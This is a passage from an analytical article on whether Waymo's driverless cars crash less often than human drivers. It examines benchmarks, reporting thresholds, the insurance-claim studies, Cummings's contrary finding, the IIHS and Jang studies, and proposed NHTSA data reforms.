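Waymo's percentage reduction varies between cities mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. A single national percentage would therefore mean little, and the 82% could change as Waymo expands, even if its cars drive as before.

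The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear collisions, where injury crashes are 48% below the benchmark. These collisions account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 182 injury crashes, or nearly half. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, and the category includes crashes in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the amount of data for the smaller group, which is Waymo's cars, since human drivers in these cities cover billions of miles. Waymo illustrates this with an earlier set of 34 air-bag crashes in 71.1 million miles. With that set, increasing the human mileage beyond 100 million miles hardly narrows the confidence interval.

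Pooling every mile since the service began is also a problem because Waymo keeps changing its software. Philip Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Nearly four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles date from after January 2025, so the early software has little effect on the overall average. But that average can't show how the latest version performs, and splitting the miles by version would leave too few serious crashes in each group to draw firm conclusions.

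### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re has compared Waymo with human drivers using third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party responsible for an injury or damage. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Kusano and colleagues, the researchers counted only claims that had ended in a payment or probably would, and took their human benchmark from the postcodes where Waymo operates. Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims.

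The second study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which had fewer claims than the average car. According to Waymo, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

These studies provide a useful second source of evidence on crashes because they don't use NHTSA's reports or police records. Paid claims are also a rough measure of responsibility, whereas Waymo's other comparisons include crashes in which someone drove into a Waymo stopped at a red light. But the studies aren't an independent evaluation of the company, because Waymo staff co-wrote them and the rate of claims per mile still depends on Waymo's mileage figures.

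### Cummings's opposite result

In 2024, Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who criticised Autopilot's record, compared California crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in 2021 and 2022 with a national rate of police-reported crashes. According to Kusano and colleagues, she found that Waymo's crash rate was four times the human rate, a statistically significant difference.

They reply that the conclusion is incorrect because it compares crash rates with different reporting thresholds, and they show that this mismatch is enough to produce the result. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 16.5 includes crashes of all kinds, while the national rate of 4.10 includes only police-reported crashes. The first rate is 4.0 times the second.

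Waymo's researchers are right on this point. Their San Francisco data, which run to October 2023, contain 29 crashes of moving or temporarily stopped Waymo cars, but police reports exist for only three. Counting only those three gives 1.7 crashes per million miles, compared with 5.86 for human drivers in the city. This changes the fleet's result from four times as bad as human drivers to 71% better. With only three crashes, the estimate is very imprecise, and its confidence interval runs from 5% better to 95% better.

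They also object that Cummings used a national average and left out unreported human crashes. Both criticisms are fair, but these two corrections alone don't reverse her result. San Francisco's police-reported rate is about 40% above the national one, and adding an estimate of unreported crashes raises the benchmark to 10.5. Waymo's rate for all crashes is still 57% higher, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance. So the fourfold figure is wrong, but the evidence from that period doesn't show that Waymo had fewer minor crashes in San Francisco.

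Another criticism is that Cummings mixed driverless miles with test drives that had a person behind the wheel. That makes her figure a poor measure of the driverless service. But Kusano and colleagues did not correct these faults and rerun the analysis on her data, and their figures cover a different period.

Cummings's more recent criticism, which Zipper quotes, is that safety claims mean little without information about the remote staff who help the cars. This doesn't address the mismatch in thresholds. Waymo responded that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice. Remote help affects how much credit the software deserves, but it doesn't undermine the crash rate of the service as a whole, which includes whatever those staff contribute.

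### Can outsiders check Waymo's figures?

Waymo chooses the method, runs the studies and supplies the mileage. Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis of autonomous vehicle safety and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo pointed to the files it publishes online. The files list each crash with its NHTSA report number and outcome, the driverless miles in each city, and the human crashes and mileage in each map cell. Anyone can use them to repeat the calculation, try another benchmark or add back the crashes Waymo excludes.

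The files don't include the driving logs behind the mileage, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the mileage itself. Even the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, relied on mileage from Waymo because no other robotaxi company's was available.

Waymo's injury rate would equal the human benchmark only if its cars had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. A smaller overstatement of the mileage would exaggerate the percentage reduction, but Waymo's rate would still be lower than the benchmark.

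*Where ADS Crashes Differ* partially checks Waymo's results without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types in robotaxi and human crashes. If robotaxis reduce intersection crashes more than crashes overall, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their total, and the paper's results agree in direction with Waymo's. This supports Waymo's results on how the reduction varies by crash type, but it can't confirm the overall crash rate, because a fleet that had every type of crash twice as often would have the same mix.

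### Average drivers or careful ones?

Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers on the road, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that this standard is far too low, noting that public transport riders die at about a tenth of the rate of drivers.

Waymo says it uses the average because it wants to measure how its cars affect current road safety. That is a sensible standard for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, if their trips replace a typical mix of human driving. It is less suitable for a sober, attentive person deciding whether to drive or take a Waymo, because that person probably crashes less often than average.

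A benchmark for careful drivers would need counts of both their crashes and the miles they drive. Police often record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions against a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the hazard. Waymo can't readily turn this model into a real-world crash rate, because even good drivers don't pay attention all the time.

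A rough calculation suggests how much the choice could matter. Suppose that impaired and distracted driving made up a tenth of miles but half of injury crashes. The injury rate for the remaining miles would be about 2.1 per million, compared with 3.77 for all miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 68% lower. For careful drivers to match Waymo, impaired and distracted driving would have to cause about 84% of injury crashes while still making up a tenth of miles.

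Waymo's cars often replace a taxi or an Uber, so professional drivers may be the more relevant standard, but the evidence on them is limited. A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, which Kusano and colleagues discuss, found 15.5 crashes per million miles for human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco in 2020 and 14.1 for Waymo's driverless cars in 2022 and 2023. Waymo's rate was only 9% lower, but the comparison includes crashes of all severities and covers less than a million Waymo miles, and it isn't clear how minor a crash the human drivers had to report.

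## Have researchers outside Waymo reached the same result?

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety calculated in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the same federal crash reports and mileage as Waymo's own researchers. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, whereas the Institute's researchers left the human rate unchanged and removed the Waymo crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported.

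### How the Institute sorted the crashes

The researchers started with 1,692 reports on automated driving systems, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. General Motors, for instance, filed a copy of every report from Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded another 239 because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or the event was too minor to call a crash, such as a parking gate arm hitting a car. They excluded two more because the narratives were too incomplete to judge. That left 736 crashes. The Washington Post's count of Tesla crashes is coincidentally also 736, but the two sets don't overlap.

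The three authors then read the narratives. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They accepted an answer when two of them agreed and discussed the rest. An air bag deployment always made a crash reportable, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene generally did not. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79. They counted both groups as police-reportable, which together made up 22% of the 736 crashes.

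Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of the 89 while driverless. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, not counting freeways. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49. Waymo's own figure is 82%, although both of the rates behind it are more than twice as high. The match is partly luck because the periods differ, but the two methods produced similar results despite handling the reporting problem in opposite ways.

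The narratives also show who hit whom in front-to-rear collisions, which Waymo's published data don't. In the 15 such collisions between two vehicles, the Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and another driver ran into the Waymo 13 times. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, a difference just short of statistical significance. Collisions with cyclists were the only crash type with a higher rate than among human drivers, at 19% above. That rate is based on three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high.

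### Why the threshold decides the answer

How Waymo's driverless cars compare with human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. The cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers set 308 of them aside as too minor. They didn't calculate a rate for all 372, but the numbers in their tables give about 7.4 per million miles, or 83% above the human rate. Counting only the 25 driverless crashes that received a firm "yes" gives 0.5 per million, or 88% below it.

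Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of the study, noting that data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The result does depend on how the crashes are sorted, but using all 372 would repeat the mismatch in thresholds behind Missy Cummings's fourfold figure.

### Differences between cities

The table gives the results by city. The last column shows Waymo's miles in each city multiplied by the human rate there, a calculation that Teoh and colleagues did not make.

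| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 131 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 38 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 21 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 2 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 192 |

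The overall human rate of 4.06 is weighted by how much people drive in each city, and Waymo's miles are distributed differently. Los Angeles supplied 41% of the human miles but 10% of Waymo's. San Francisco, which had the lowest human rate, supplied 12% of the human miles and 32% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities gives 192 expected crashes. Waymo's 64 crashes are 67% below that, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

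The mileage data for human drivers is also flawed. The official figure for Phoenix fell by 18% in 2024 and San Francisco's rose by 29%, while recorded crashes barely changed, which suggests an error or a change in how the states report. The 2024 figures matter because Waymo drove four-fifths of its miles that year. However, using the 2023 human rates wherever they exist barely changes the expected number of crashes, which comes to about 195.

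Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly above the human rate, but one fewer crash would have brought it down to about half the human rate, so this result is very weak evidence.

In San Francisco, Waymo drove 16 million miles and the reduction was only 35%. Part of the reason is that Waymo operated roughly within the city, while the human figures cover a much larger area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places. Kusano and colleagues had put the human rate at 5.86 using police records for the city alone. Waymo's rate of 1.56 would be 73% lower than that, though the years and vehicle types don't match exactly.

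California's records of minor crashes are incomplete, which also makes the human crash rate look lower than it is. People were hurt in 53% of the recorded crashes involving human drivers there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters below the human rate, much as it was elsewhere.

Drivers in Arizona had to report crashes with damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may inflate the human crash rate in Phoenix, where Waymo drove most. But Waymo's injury rate in Phoenix was also 81% lower than the human rate, and the damage threshold doesn't affect that comparison.

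### How much depends on the authors' judgement?

Teoh and colleagues say the subjective coding may be the study's main weakness. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded about 128 of the 308 driverless crashes they set aside. That would be a large number of errors, but there are signs that they excluded too many crashes.

NHTSA's files mention the police in 68% of the crashes that the authors judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. The authors conclude from this that, if anything, they counted too many crashes as reportable. Yet these percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the authors counted as reportable. Officers may come because a stopped robotaxi is blocking a road, so not all of these crashes would have led to a report for a human driver. If 16% of Waymo's 308 minor crashes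 belonged in the count, its total would be about 113, still 41% below the expected 192.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a comparison of crash types, Doyeon Jang used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test. The model classified 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable, compared with the Institute's 21.6%. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would give about 79 crashes, or 59% fewer than expected. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but Waymo still has fewer crashes than expected under plausible changes to the coding.

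### How independent is the study?

The Institute paid for the study, but Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage. The difference would disappear only if Waymo had reported three times as many miles as it drove.

Eric Teoh and David Kidd also worked with Waymo staff and other researchers on the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist (2025), a set of recommendations for comparing the crash rates of automated and human driving. Waymo designs its studies to comply with the checklist and says it is becoming an international standard. Under the heading of research partners, Waymo's safety page also quotes the Institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness.

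The checklist's advice is mostly about avoiding misleading comparisons, and readers can judge it on its merits. For example, it recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet averages 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both fleets average 250,000 more miles per crash than human drivers, but the first fleet's crash rate is 25% lower than the human rate and the second's is 50% lower.

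The Institute and Waymo used the same checklist, so they may also share its blind spots. Both compare the cars with average drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". But the two teams made opposite choices about unreported crashes, so the checklist did not force them to agree.

### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, on the way to a passenger or between trips. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo had someone aboard. Waymo's injury rate per mile is therefore lower partly because its cars carry fewer people who could be hurt.

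Jang measured this effect across all companies' driverless cars. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving robotaxis and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the robotaxi was carrying passengers, the share rose to 44%. Leaving out the empty cars narrows the gap from 37.5 percentage points to 21.8, so Jang attributes about 42% of the gap to empty cars. This figure is approximate because trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

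The 42% refers to how often a crash hurts someone, not to the number of injury crashes per mile. The Institute's figures allow a rough test of the rate per mile. If crashes involving Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as those involving its occupied ones, counting unknown severities as injuries, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 14. Its rate would still be about 61% below the human rate.

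Whether to make this adjustment depends on the question. Someone choosing between driving and taking a robotaxi should ignore the empty miles, as far as the data permit. For a city, an injury that doesn't happen because a car was empty is a benefit, although extra traffic from empty cars could reduce or reverse that benefit.

### Fatal crashes

The study found no fatal crashes of automated vehicles through 2024, but this is weak evidence because they had driven only 50 million miles. In the four areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes on average, and about a third of the time it would have none by chance.

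Waymo's cars have since been in at least two fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco and killed a passenger in one of them. An empty Waymo was among the six vehicles it struck. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that nobody blamed the Waymo and that, according to federal records, this was the first fatal US collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Both crashes belong in a rate that counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human rate does.

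Waymo's headline results combine deaths and serious injuries. Its cars had about three such crashes in 271.3 million miles through June 2026, so police reports can have confirmed at most about three fatal crashes. At the Institute's rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance. The difference between three and six could be chance, since a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

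### A comparison without mileage

Because Jang's method doesn't require mileage data, it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. The study compares 828 robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 of them driverless, with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the robotaxi narratives into the crash types used in the national sample. Jang then repeated the comparison with several definitions of a reportable crash and accepted only differences that appeared under all of them.

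Single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, with a ratio between 0.19 and 0.56. For turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the ratio was between 0.23 and 0.46. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, so correcting its errors would widen the difference. NHTSA's coded fields can't show how many turn-across-path crashes the model missed. The model would need to have missed more than half of them to explain the lower share, but Jang's attempt to confirm the finding from the coded fields alone failed under some assumptions.

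A 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang discusses, found accidents less likely with automation than with human drivers in most situations, but about twice as frequent when turning and five times as frequent at dawn or dusk. These results seem to conflict with Jang's, but they don't directly contradict them, because the study pooled cars using driver assistance with self-driving cars and compared the odds of an accident in matched conditions.

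Jang and the Institute agree that robotaxis hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Sudden braking by robotaxis could explain part of this imbalance, although Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

Jang also identifies two problems with using NHTSA's files. One is that a tow usually suggests heavy damage, but a robotaxi company may send a truck for any car that can't continue by itself, even after a light knock. Across 2,450 crashes up to August 2026, only the robotaxi needed a tow in 791, while the other vehicle did in 159. If an analyst treats every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share among robotaxis as among human drivers, but none remain in the robotaxi group if only tows of the other vehicle count.

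The field that shows who was driving can also mislead analysts. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" but Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who selects "none" gets 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including "remote" adds 120 more, but some of those cars may have had a person steering from a distance.

Both studies also rely on the companies' own narratives. NHTSA's coded points of contact show that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified it that way from the narratives in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the coded fields for the rear-end result. The Institute's researchers used the narratives to judge that the Waymo car was not the main cause in 54 of its 64 crashes, so that finding deserves some caution.

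### Cruise, Zoox and the missing mileage

Neither study gives a crash rate for any company except Waymo. The Institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but had no usable mileage for either. Jang's method covers both companies but produces only shares, not rates.

The share of crashes that are serious is a poor basis for comparing companies, because it also rises if a company's cars have fewer minor scrapes. The Institute judged 35% of Cruise's crashes police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but the two fleets drove in different places and years. Nearly all of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes happened in 2023, mostly in San Francisco. Cruise stopped driverless operation that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

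Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also propose that the agency:

- mark the most complete report on each crash, so that researchers needn't remove duplicates by hand
- record damage in fixed categories, such as a scratched bumper or broken glass, in place of phrases like "minor damage"
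- use the injury scale found in police records
- show whether software, a person in the car or a remote driver was in control just before impact, and distinguish remote driving from remote advice
- stop companies from withholding an entire narrative

Researchers could then calculate crash rates as soon as NHTSA released new data. Three people read the narratives of 977 incidents by hand, and the number of incidents is growing quickly, even though the 2025 amendment removed some minor crashes. The Institute's president, David Harkey, said in the IIHS announcement that the present system isn't good enough for "continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

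According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the patchwork of data. NHTSA had refused to collect mileage two months before the Institute published its study.
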